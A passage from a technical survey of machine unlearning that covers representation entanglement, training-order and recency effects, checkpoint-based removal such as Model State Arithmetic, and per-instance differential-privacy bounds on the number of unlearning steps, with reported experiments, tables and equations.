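They therefore replaced the random labels with predictions from a small "teacher" network trained on the retained images that most resemble the forget set. In this method, Local Teacher Distillation, the teacher predicts a probability for each likely class of each forget-set image, and the main model trains on these predictions. In the couch experiment, the model classified 53% of the removed couches correctly, compared with 47% for the retrained model and 73% after random labelling. On the retained couches,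 it scored 97%, compared with 88% after random labelling.

The choice of training images for the teacher mattered a lot. With a teacher trained on random retained images, the model classified only 20% of the removed couch images correctly, which is far too low. Unlearning is most likely to harm the model's predictions on retained images that resemble the removed ones, but those images also provide the best information about what a retrained model would predict.

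### Entanglement and memorization are different

Zhao and colleagues tested whether memorized images are simply the ones with unusual embeddings by calculating the entanglement score of each forget set from their memorization experiment. On CIFAR-10, the score was about 21,100 for the set with low memorization, 32,800 for the middle set and 14,700 for the high set, so it didn't rise or fall steadily with memorization. All three scores were far above that of the "high" set in the entanglement experiment. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. Grouping examples by memorization therefore doesn't also separate them by entanglement.

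The huge scores arise partly because the formula measures distance only between the averages of the two sets. Memorized images come from every class, so their average lies close to the centre of the data even if each image is far from its neighbours. A random 3,000 of the 45,000 training images would score roughly 13,000, so even the "high" set in the entanglement experiment was much easier to tell apart from the retain set than a random set would be. The score is useful for comparing forget sets that each occupy one region, but less useful for a scattered set.

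Entanglement and memorization can still occur together. Average memorization rose with entanglement in the image experiment, and Liu and colleagues found that the more entangled examples in their language-model tests also tended to be more memorized. Their method compares the embedding of each forget-set example with the average embedding of the retained data and pushes harder to remove the closest ones, even though removing these should do the most damage. They treat closeness as an easily computed sign of how much work an example takes to remove.

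In one test on TOFU, the full method raised the forget quality score from 0.09 to 0.79. The method also uses estimates of the retrained model's outputs to limit over-forgetting, so the stronger unlearning on entangled examples may not explain the improvement.

### Random strings and ordinary sentences

In a translation experiment, Baluta and colleagues compared removing ordinary sentences, which resemble the rest of the training data, with removing random strings, or canaries, which don't. The canaries took more steps of gradient ascent to remove, but removing them harmed translation quality less. The examples appeared 1, 10 or 100 times in training, and the contrast held when both kinds appeared equally often.

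To find out why, Baluta and colleagues examined similar sentences outside the forget set. For each sentence they were removing, they took the ten closest by embedding from another group of training sentences, which gave just over 420 neighbours. The model also lost its preference for these neighbours, and did so before its translation quality began to fall.

The canaries had much less in common than the ordinary sentences did. Earlier researchers often started every canary with the same phrase, such as "My secret is:", so making one canary less likely could also lower the probability of the rest. Baluta and colleagues avoided this by making the whole string random. Gradient ascent on one canary then had little effect on the others, so the method had to remove each one more or less separately. Removing one ordinary sentence helped to remove others, which saved steps, but the same updates also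 damaged similar sentences that the model should have kept.

The same measure hardly changed for similar sentences that the model had never trained on, even though translation quality dropped on a test that also uses new sentences. This can happen because the measure compares the loss on each sentence with the loss on other unseen sentences, so it stays about the same if they all get worse together.

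Resemblance may explain only part of the contrast, because a random string also differs from a sentence in length and in how the model learns it.

Two texts can resemble each other in topic or in form, and form may matter more in unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied unlearned models that recover removed knowledge after further training on harmless text. Training on text with the same sentence structure as the removed text restored more of that knowledge than training on text about the same topic. The similarly structured text also had gradients and internal representations closer to those of the removed text. This was true after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Removing one person's biography might therefore do more damage to another person's biography in the same format than to an essay about the first person. The paper suggests rewording the forget set in many sentence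 structures, so that unlearning doesn't mainly suppress the shared template.

### Training a model to keep biology separate

All these comparisons used different data for the entangled and less entangled cases, so the data could also differ in memorization, length or something else. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods the same and changed the model.

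The experiment used six language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text and formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" group, which the unlearning methods never trained on. Everything else was the retain set.

Wybitul and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking to separate biology from other knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents the method as a way to confine knowledge to chosen weights so that developers can remove it. In each of the network's 16 layers, the team reserved for biology 1 of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word further.

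Training then depends on the article:

- For a biology article, only the reserved weights change.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- For the remaining articles, the whole network trains as usual.

Wybitul and colleagues trained the six models with this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, and with ordinary training before that. They didn't delete the reserved part afterwards or give the unlearning methods any information about it.

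On all three measures of separation, including the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues, biology moved further from the retained articles as the share of masked training rose, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. The adjacent articles also moved away from the retained ones, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They then tried three unlearning methods with several settings and five random seeds each. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third method was RMU, which the Hubble experiments also used.

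Wybitul and colleagues measured how hard the data was to remove by the collateral damage at a fixed level of forgetting. They compared the models when the average loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes a typical token about a third less likely. With weighted gradient ascent, the loss on the retain set rose about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated ones. The ratio was also about four with RMU, but only 1.3 with weight divergence regularization.

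Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result. The models fell into the same two groups by damage as by separation, with the 0%, 20% and 40% models in one group and the rest in the other. The result also held for the adjacent articles, where the ordinary model was damaged about four times as much. With RMU, the damage to the retain set was very small for every model, and the 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones. There was no clear order among the models on the adjacent articles.

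With weight divergence regularization, the error ranges overlapped. This method never trains on the forget set, so it has no forget-set gradient to overlap with the retained data, which might explain the weaker effect.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across forget sets. Changing how the model stored the biology articles changed the damage, even though the articles were the same in every comparison. Differences in length, rarity or inherent difficulty of removal therefore can't explain the result.

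The experiment still doesn't isolate entanglement completely. Selective Gradient Masking also concentrates biology in a few known weights, which may reduce damage even if the representations overlap. The models started with different losses, so a 0.4 rise in loss may not mean that the same amount of biology was removed from each. The five seeds repeated only the unlearning, so there was just one trained model at each level of separation.

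### From a whole subject to a single example

A removal request may concern one article instead of all of biology. The gradient-overlap argument applies to both cases, and Dolgova and Stich's calculation is about a single deleted example. But Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other subjects, not biology articles from each other. In one of their models, an article about frogs shares a very small part of the network with thousands of other biology articles that should be kept. Removing the frog article could do as much damage as in an ordinary model, or more, but Wybitul and colleagues didn't test this.

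Removing a whole subject also requires a larger change to the model than removing one typical article. A model retrained without any biology would be much worse at biology, while one retrained without a typical article would be almost the same as before, as with the typical photographs of cars. A large update to remove such an article damages the model needlessly. An article full of unusual details needs more change, but it may also share fewer features with the rest of the data, as the canaries did.

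Separating knowledge during training also requires developers to know in advance what people will want to remove. They can label biology articles or write facts in separate sentences, but they can't reserve part of the network for each of millions of documents.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) instead deals with the overlap after training. Its method first removes the forget set while protecting only the retained examples that are less similar to it. It then restores performance on the most similar ones using gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that points in an unwanted direction. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but its image tests removed subclasses, so they too test the removal of groups rather than single examples.

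## Does it matter when in training the example was seen?

Two equally common and equally unusual texts can leave different traces in a model if it trained on one early and the other late. Later training may already have overwritten the early text by the time someone asks to remove it. Whatever is left may take more or less work to remove than the traces of a recent text. Researchers have measured this fading in pretraining, but have tested how timing affects removal almost entirely in fine-tuned models.

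### Examples that fade on their own

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models on the same data, but gave one model in each pair a few extra examples that it could only memorize. Both models then continued training without those examples. At intervals, the researchers ran a privacy attack to test whether the extra examples were still detectable. They counted an example as forgotten once the attack's success rate fell to a chosen level, such as 50% for a test with two equally likely answers.

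The traces faded in image, speech and language models. For speech and language, the researchers used canaries and measured "exposure", or how highly the model ranks the real canary among all the strings it could have been. Each drop of 1 in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. In the speech model, canaries repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 when training on them stopped and 5.6 after 10,000 more steps, so an attacker would need about 330 times as many guesses. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, close to the level for strings the model had never trained on. In a small language model trained on web text, the traces of the canaries disappeared within 10,000 steps.

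Repeated examples and unusual ones faded more slowly. When an image classifier trained on images ten times, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. With a single repetition, it was already below 70% after 200 steps. Images added just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also faded more slowly than those added just after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite them quickly.

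Wei and colleagues used the Hubble suite's randomly inserted texts to test whether timing in pretraining matters. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Two of the models received the inserted texts in only one half of training, and the other four in only one quarter. The model that received them in the first quarter showed no memorization of them at the end of training, although its intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) showed that it had memorized texts earlier. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than one that received them evenly throughout training.

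Spacing can't explain why the first-quarter model's memorization faded and the last-quarter model's didn't, because the copies were equally close together in both. Fitting the copies into a quarter of training does put them closer together, which might have helped both models memorize the texts.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found similar fading in OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. Questions from standard tests, inserted partway through pretraining, gave the models an advantage on those tests that shrank considerably as training continued. How quickly a smaller model forgot depended strongly on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The paper tracked forgetting over about 120 steps at one setting and 62,500 at another.

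If the effect of a text seen early in training has faded completely, the model already behaves like one retrained without it. The best removal method is then to leave the model alone, as with the typical photographs of cars, because gradient ascent could only damage it.

### Texts that don't fade

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of language models with public training data and checkpoints, reported an apparently different result. It tested whether models memorize more of the data that comes late in training and found that memorized sequences were spread almost evenly over the training run. The paper concluded that training order has little effect on memorization.

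Repetition may explain the difference. Most text that these models can recite appears many times in the training data. With hundreds of copies of a passage, the position of any one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on it. Hubble's timing models, by contrast, were trained on no further copies after their half or quarter ended.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to memorized passages between exposures. They took 32 memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data and 32 with five or fewer, plus similar passages that the models hadn't memorized. At each Pythia checkpoint, they estimated whether updates from other training data would raise or lower the loss on these passages.

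Updates from other data tended to undo the memorization of the common passages, especially in the lower layers, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep reciting them. Such updates had almost no effect on average on the memorization of the rare passages. Some texts can therefore stay memorized through a long stretch of training without being seen again, apparently because the weight changes that store them are nearly at right angles to most other updates.

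The evidence for this is indirect. Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates because Pythia's public checkpoints lack some of the information needed to reproduce the real ones. A gap also opened between the loss on the rare memorized passages and the loss on the other passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. The memorized passages had at most five copies each, so most of them had probably not appeared by then, and at least some of the early gap must come from their being easier to predict.

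### Faded or only hidden?

An attack that tests whether an example was used in training can fail because the example's influence is gone or because other influences hide it. Jagielski and colleagues showed the difference by giving an attacker the whole training set and the exact order of the batches. The attacker could then repeat the training run with and without the example and compare both results with the real model. For examples used in the fifth pass through the data, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 passes. An attacker who didn't know the batch order found the same examples steadily harder to detect. Forgetting therefore protects an example partly because outsiders don't know the random choices made during training.

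A model's internal activity can also retain traces of when it was trained on particular data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in turn and found a direction in its internal activity along which the datasets lined up in training order. Training on an earlier dataset again moved it to the "most recent" end. Thirty further passes over all six datasets mixed together did not erase the ordering. This result is about whole datasets rather than single examples, but it suggests that tests based only on a model's answers may overstate how much the effect of earlier training has faded.

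### The recency effect

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested whether recently learned material is harder to remove. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in turn: general instructions, facts about invented authors (TOFU), school mathematics, and refusals to answer harmful questions. The refusals were the forget set. They trained each base model four times, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three datasets in the same order.

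They then ran one pass of unlearning on the refusals, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The table shows how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell, so a higher number means faster forgetting.

| Model and method | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, gradient ascent | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, gradient ascent | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
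| Llama 13B, gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B, gradient ascent | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| Llama 1B, SimNPO | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 13B, SimNPO | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SimNPO | 0.74 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 14B, SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

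For the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent made refusals about 2,700 times less likely when they had come first in training, but only 1.2 times less likely when they had come last. For Qwen 14B, gradient ascent more than doubled the likelihood of refusals that had come last.

Forgetting was slowest for the last position in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, including all five with NPO. Yu and colleagues mention only one of the two exceptions, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO. The other, which appears in their figures, is Qwen 14B with SimNPO, which forgot refusals from the last position faster than those from the first or second.

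The main difference in the table is between material with no later training and material followed by at least one more stage. Older material was not steadily easier to remove. Material in the first position was often slower to remove than material in the third, and for Qwen 14B with gradient ascent it was nearly as resistant as material in the last.

"Hard" here means slow to forget, since nobody retrained the models without the refusals for comparison. The score also covers 20 rewordings of the refusal that weren't in the forget set, so it measures the removal of a behaviour rather than of particular examples.

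Examples seen last often looked easier to remove when judged by collateral damage. In Llama 1B, gradient ascent changed the model's answers about the TOFU authors much less when the refusals had come last. The recency effect may therefore arise partly because the same updates changed these models less overall. A fairer comparison would measure the damage at a fixed level of forgetting. The pattern also isn't reliable. When Yu and colleagues raised the learning rate for Qwen 1.5B, the model with refusals last was both the slowest to forget and the most damaged.

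### Why the last stage might resist

Yu and colleagues suggest that the model fits the last dataset especially closely because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training. As the steps get smaller, the weights settle into a good solution for the current data, and unlearning then has to move them out of it.

The recency effect remained when the Qwen 1.5B experiment was repeated with a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually instead of mostly in the final steps. This rules out one particular schedule as the cause, but both schedules end with a low learning rate, so it doesn't test whether that low rate causes the effect. Fine-tuning with a constant learning rate would be a better test.

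A low final learning rate can't by itself explain why the last position is different, because the researchers restarted the schedule for every dataset, so the refusals received the same falling rate in all four positions. The low rate could make a difference only in combination with the effect of later datasets, which move the weights away from the solution they had settled into. When the refusals come last, no further training moves the weights. This fits the sharp difference between the third and last positions, where a single further stage of mathematics was usually enough to make forgetting much faster.

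Another possible explanation is that the model already gives recently learned answers a higher probability before unlearning. That can't be the whole explanation, because some Llama models with nearly identical predictions at that point still diverged once unlearning began. With NPO, the effect appeared at every learning rate tried on Qwen 1.5B, but only at the larger ones on a Llama model.

A smaller experiment suggests that timing also affects how far forgetting spreads. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three replies to each of 40 harmful questions: a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. They used all six possible orders, then removed one of the compliant wordings with gradient ascent. In four orders, only that wording became less likely, but in the two where the model had learned it first, the other compliant wording also became less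 likely than the refusal. Older material may therefore be easier to remove as a behaviour and not just as a string of words.

### One method can't suit every training order

Yu and colleagues also proved a result about linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They considered applying the same unlearning method to two models trained on the same data in different orders.

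1. Train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Each stage fits its own data while keeping the weights close to where the previous stage left them. The two models almost always end with different weights.
2. Run gradient ascent on the same forget set in both models. With $k$ forget examples, inputs $X$, correct answers $y$ and step size $\eta$, each step changes the weights $\theta$ by

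$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_{t-1} - y)$$

3. Subtract one model's update from the other's. The answers $y$ cancel, which leaves the difference between the weights, $\Delta$:

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

4. Every step multiplies the part of the difference that affects the forget examples by a factor greater than 1. That part therefore grows exponentially, and so does the gap between the two models' predictions on a sufficiently large test set.

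Suppose two models' values for one prediction start 0.01 apart, and the gap grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the gap is about 1.2. If success means coming within 0.5 of the retrained model's prediction, at most one of the two models can succeed, because two numbers within 0.5 of the same target are at most 1 apart.

The theorem covers only "local" methods, which use nothing but gradients on the forget set. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, change the original training or rely on certified procedures. NegGrad+, SCRUB and many other methods in the earlier image experiments train on retained data, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

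The result also shows only that the models diverge eventually. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, so the growth that separates the two models also tends to drive each away from any sensible target. In practice, developers would stop much sooner, so the language-model experiments are more relevant because they show differences within a few steps. After one pass of unlearning, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems could differ by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

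Giving each model its own standard, retrained in the same order as the original, would only delay the problem. The two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep diverging, so eventually the unlearned models can't both match their standards. Separate standards would, however, be closer to the formal definition, which compares unlearning with the same training algorithm run on less data.

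The theorem shows that a method which ignores the training history can't guarantee the right result for every history. It doesn't predict the recency effect, since it gives no reason why the last dataset should be the slowest to remove.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers often save checkpoints during training in case a run fails. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, used them to bring some of the training history into unlearning. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), takes a checkpoint from before the model trained on the forget set and trains a copy of it on that set. The resulting change in the weights is an estimate of the forget set's effect, which MSA subtracts from the final model:

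$$\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} = \theta_{\mathrm{final}} - \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the old checkpoint, $\theta_1$ is the same checkpoint after training on the forget set, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. An optional second term adds back the effect of a small sample of retained data. Task vectors work similarly but start from the final model, which has already learned the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues argue that task vectors therefore estimate the forget set's effect less accurately.

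The test of MSA used OLMo-2-7B, a model pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on TOFU. MSA was then used to remove a tenth of the authors described in TOFU. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false ones. The table shows the share of answers that met each goal.

| | No longer gives the forgotten fact | Closest to the retrained model's answer | Keeps other authors' facts |
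|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Retrained model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2.2 trillion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3.7 trillion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Task vector | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
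| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

MSA worked about as well with a checkpoint from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier as with the one from just before training on TOFU, but it did noticeably worse with the oldest checkpoint. RMU removed more facts and did less damage, but it often refused to answer, so its answers rarely resembled the retrained model's. Even the best version of MSA matched the retrained model on fewer than half of the questions.

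The age of the checkpoint mattered less when the forget set contained false information about well-known people and things. Training on these documents had cut OLMo's accuracy on related questions from 49.8% to 37.6%. MSA raised it to 47.8% with the latest checkpoint and 45.7% with the oldest, compared with 38.5% for task vectors. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false information has a distinctive effect on the weights, which even an old checkpoint can capture.

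In a test on books, MSA sometimes removed too much. One membership inference attack scored 0.45 on the retrained model and 0.37 after MSA with the latest checkpoint, but only 0.04 after MSA with the checkpoint from 2.2 trillion tokens. The paper's scoring hides this over-forgetting because it counts any score below the retrained model's as complete success.

### When the target isn't the last thing learned

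In all of these tests, the forget set came at the end of training, so Rezaei and colleagues ran another in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. After that, the model already failed to give the fact to be forgotten on 48% of questions, compared with 83% for a model trained without the forget set. The extra training had apparently made the model forget some of the facts.

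MSA raised this to 83% with a checkpoint from before TOFU and to 73% with one saved after TOFU but before the web text. The difference was much larger on TOFU's forget quality test, where the earlier checkpoint gave a p-value of 0.70 and the later one about 0.000000001. A p-value near zero means the model is easy to distinguish from the retrained one. So the checkpoint has to come from before the model first saw the target.

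This is a problem for text that appears throughout the training data. If a song is quoted on thousands of web pages, there may be no useful checkpoint from before its first appearance. The experiment also doesn't show whether older targets are harder for MSA than recent ones. In addition, 20 million tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

### When recent data is the cheapest to remove

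Checkpoints can also reduce the compute needed for exact removal. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that save checkpoints as they add parts of the data, so that retraining can start from a checkpoint saved before training reached the forget set. Developers have mostly used these methods for training after pretraining.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, went further and recorded the order of the batches, the random seeds and the learning rates. To remove an example, the system returns to the last checkpoint before the example was first used and repeats the rest of the run with a blank in its place. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run from the same checkpoint with the same blanks.

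The computation this method needs depends on when the forget set first appeared in training. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, removing examples from early in the run required repeating the whole run, compared with 80% of it for examples from the middle and 41% for late ones. If difficulty is measured by computation, early examples are the hardest to remove with this method, which is the reverse of the recency effect.

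The advantage mostly disappears when the forget set is scattered across the training run. With $m$ examples at random positions, the developer must repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of training on average, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. That is half of the run for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. The method also works only if the developer kept these records during the original run.

### What researchers have tested in pretraining

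The evidence that early examples fade comes partly from real pretraining, including Hubble's 1-billion-parameter models and OLMo models of up to 7 billion. The evidence for a recency effect in removal comes only from fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the effect may differ when all the weights can change. MSA used checkpoints from pretraining, but the examples it targeted were added afterwards.

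*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that models lose fine-tuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge, which seems to contradict the recency effect. But it compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones, and these differ in much more than timing, since a model has probably trained on the real ones far more often and in many more contexts. Yu and colleagues moved the same dataset to different positions in training, which isolates timing better but doesn't involve pretraining.

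Hubble's timing models could combine the advantages of both experiments, because they trained on the same texts at different points in pretraining. A researcher could try to remove the texts from the models that trained on them in the third and last quarters, then compare the results with the standard model, which never trained on them. Wei and colleagues instead ran their removal tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the texts were spread over all of training.

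## Why, in theory, should one example need more removal work than another?

The evidence so far comes from removing examples and measuring the result. One line of theory, built on differential privacy, instead sets a separate limit for each training example on the number of steps needed to remove it, based on how strongly the example affected the weights during training. Other theoretical work on unlearning, such as Tang and Khanna's, usually starts from an existing difficulty score.

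### Training with added noise

Nobody can write down the distribution of models that ordinary training produces over different random seeds. Noisy gradient descent makes the randomness explicit by adding random numbers to every update. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, studied this version:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\theta_t - \eta\nabla f_D(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\,W_t\right)$$

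Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, $f_D$ is the average loss on the dataset $D$, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. $W_t$ contains a new random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution. $\Pi$ moves the weights back into a ball of fixed radius if they leave it.

Two runs on the same data from the same starting weights end with different final weights, so training produces a distribution of models. Chien and colleagues proved that, even for non-convex models such as deep networks, this distribution eventually converges to one that depends on the dataset but not on the starting weights.

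In their removal method, the developer therefore deletes the example and continues the same noisy training on the retain set. The distribution of models then drifts from its final shape for the full dataset towards its final shape for the retain set.

Rényi divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. For every possible set of weights, it takes the ratio of the probabilities under the two distributions, then averages these ratios in a way that emphasizes the largest:

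$$D_\alpha(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

A larger $\alpha$ emphasizes the large ratios more. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. With $\alpha = 2$, two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart have a divergence of 1, and at three standard deviations it is 9. A limit on the divergence also implies the usual kind of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee.

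### Per-instance privacy loss

Standard differential privacy gives every example the same bound, which has to cover the worst possible example in the worst possible dataset. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, worked out a separate bound for each example in a given dataset.

Consider a single training step. If the batch contains the example, its gradient shifts the update by the length of that gradient, $g$. The noise hides this shift if $g$ is small compared with $s$, the standard deviation of the noise added to the gradient. If each batch contains the example with probability $q$, then for $\alpha = 2$ their one-step bound simplifies to

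$$\ln\left(1+q^2\left(e^{g^2/s^2}-1\right)\right)$$

With $q = 0.01$, this is about 0.00017 when $g = s$ and about 0.59 when $g = 3s$, roughly 3,500 times as much. A few steps with very large gradients can therefore account for most of an example's total.

The per-instance privacy loss adds up these contributions over the $T$ steps of training:

$$P(x,\alpha)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{t,\alpha}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu_t}\left[f_{t,\alpha}\big(\lVert g(x,\theta)\rVert\big)\right]$$

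Here $\nu_t$ is the distribution of weights after $t$ steps, $f_{t,\alpha}$ generalizes the one-step formula, and $C_{t,\alpha}$ is a constant for each step. Because the bound averages over $\nu_t$, it depends mostly on models that training is likely to reach, whereas the standard analysis assumes the worst possible model at every step.

Once a model predicts an example well, that example's gradient shrinks. A typical photograph of a car soon contributes almost nothing to the model's updates, while a mislabelled one keeps producing large gradients until the model memorizes it. Thudi and colleagues found lower privacy losses for correctly classified examples than for misclassified ones. For some examples, their bound on privacy loss was more than ten times tighter than the standard one.

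### The bound on removal steps

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, combined the two results. Suppose a developer trains for $T$ noisy steps, deletes example $x$, and runs $k$ more noisy steps on the retain set. The divergence from the retrained model is then at most

$$\big(a\,P(x,4\alpha)+b\,r_1\big)\,e^{-Ck/2\alpha}+r_2$$

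The constants $a$ and $b$ depend only on $\alpha$ (for $\alpha = 2$ they are 1.75 and 1.5), and $C$ depends on the loss function and the training settings. Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how far the retrained model's distribution still is from its final shape after $T$ steps. The proof has three parts:

1. Before unlearning, the gap between the original and retrained distributions is no larger than the example's privacy loss.
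2. Every noisy step on the retain set brings the distribution closer to the final shape for that set. The remaining gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, which gives the exponential term.
3. The standard of success is a model retrained for $T$ steps, which may not have reached the final shape. The term $r_2$ covers this difference. More unlearning steps can't reduce it, because they only lead towards the final shape, but longer original training can.

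To bring the gap below a target $\tau$, it is enough to run

$$k \ge \frac{2\alpha}{C}\,\ln\frac{a\,P(x,4\alpha)+b\,r_1}{\tau-r_2}$$

steps, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss. Take two examples with privacy losses of 10 and 0.1. Suppose that each step shrinks the gap by 1%, that $a = 1$, and that the original training ran long enough to make $r_1$ and $r_2$ negligible.

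| Target gap | Steps for a loss of 10 | Steps for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 688 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 1,146 | 688 |

The example with a hundred times the privacy loss takes 458 more steps at either target, so it needs about three times as many steps as the other example for the looser target and 1.7 times as many for the stricter one. An example whose loss is already below the target needs no steps, as with the typical images in earlier experiments.

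If the original training stopped early, the examples differ less. With $b\,r_1 = 5$, the difference between these two falls from 458 steps to about 107. The gap is also not guaranteed to fall below $r_2$, however many steps the developer runs.

The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough to remove an example, but fewer may work. An example with a high privacy loss might still take only a few steps to remove, so only experiments can show whether the loss correctly ranks examples by how hard they are to remove.

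### Testing the ranking

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They estimated the privacy loss for each image from a single training run by measuring the image's gradient at 35 evenly spaced checkpoints, which is far less work than computing memorization scores.

They then built five forget sets of 1,000 images each: those with the lowest losses, those with the highest, and those around the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. They measured how hard each set was to remove by fine-tuning the model on the retain set and timing how long it took to come within 5% of the retrained model, averaged over ten runs. They used three tests: accuracy on the forget set, a membership inference attack, and a check for traces of random noise they had planted in the forget-set images.

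On CIFAR-10, all three tests showed that forget sets with higher average privacy losses took longer to remove. This held for fine-tuning with and without added noise. It also held on SVHN, with a small vision transformer, and with a version of fine-tuning that pushes many weights towards zero. With forget sets of 10,000 images, the differences began to shrink because the average losses of such large sets are closer together.

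The experiment compares group averages, so it doesn't show how well the loss predicts the removal time of a single image. The sets with high losses probably also started further from the retrained model, as the theory predicts. If so, part of the result is true almost by definition, as it was for memorization.

A geometric test gave a similar result. The researchers moved in a straight line from the original model's weights to a retrained model's and measured how far the loss rose along the way. This "loss barrier" was higher for forget sets with higher privacy losses. After fine-tuning, it fell to about the level between two retrained models.

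Several simpler scores correlated strongly with the privacy loss, including the model's average confidence during training, which Zhao and colleagues had used as a substitute for memorization. The average length of an example's gradient matched it most closely. But the 600, 1,000 or 2,000 images ranked hardest by privacy loss took longer to remove than the same number ranked hardest by any of these simpler scores.

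Ordinary training adds no noise, so the researchers had to assume a small noise level to calculate the loss. The one-step formula grows roughly with $g^2/s^2$ when $s$ is very small, so assuming a tenth of the noise makes the loss about a hundred times larger. The loss is then useful for ranking examples but no longer gives a meaningful guarantee. On SVHN, the rankings at noise levels of 0.01 and 0.001 had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.99 between rankings at still lower noise levels.

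The proof also covers only the removal of a single example. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried an existing bound for groups of examples, but it gave almost the same value for forget sets that took clearly different numbers of steps to remove. Averaging the individual losses works better in practice, though nobody has proved why.

### Setting the noise for each deletion

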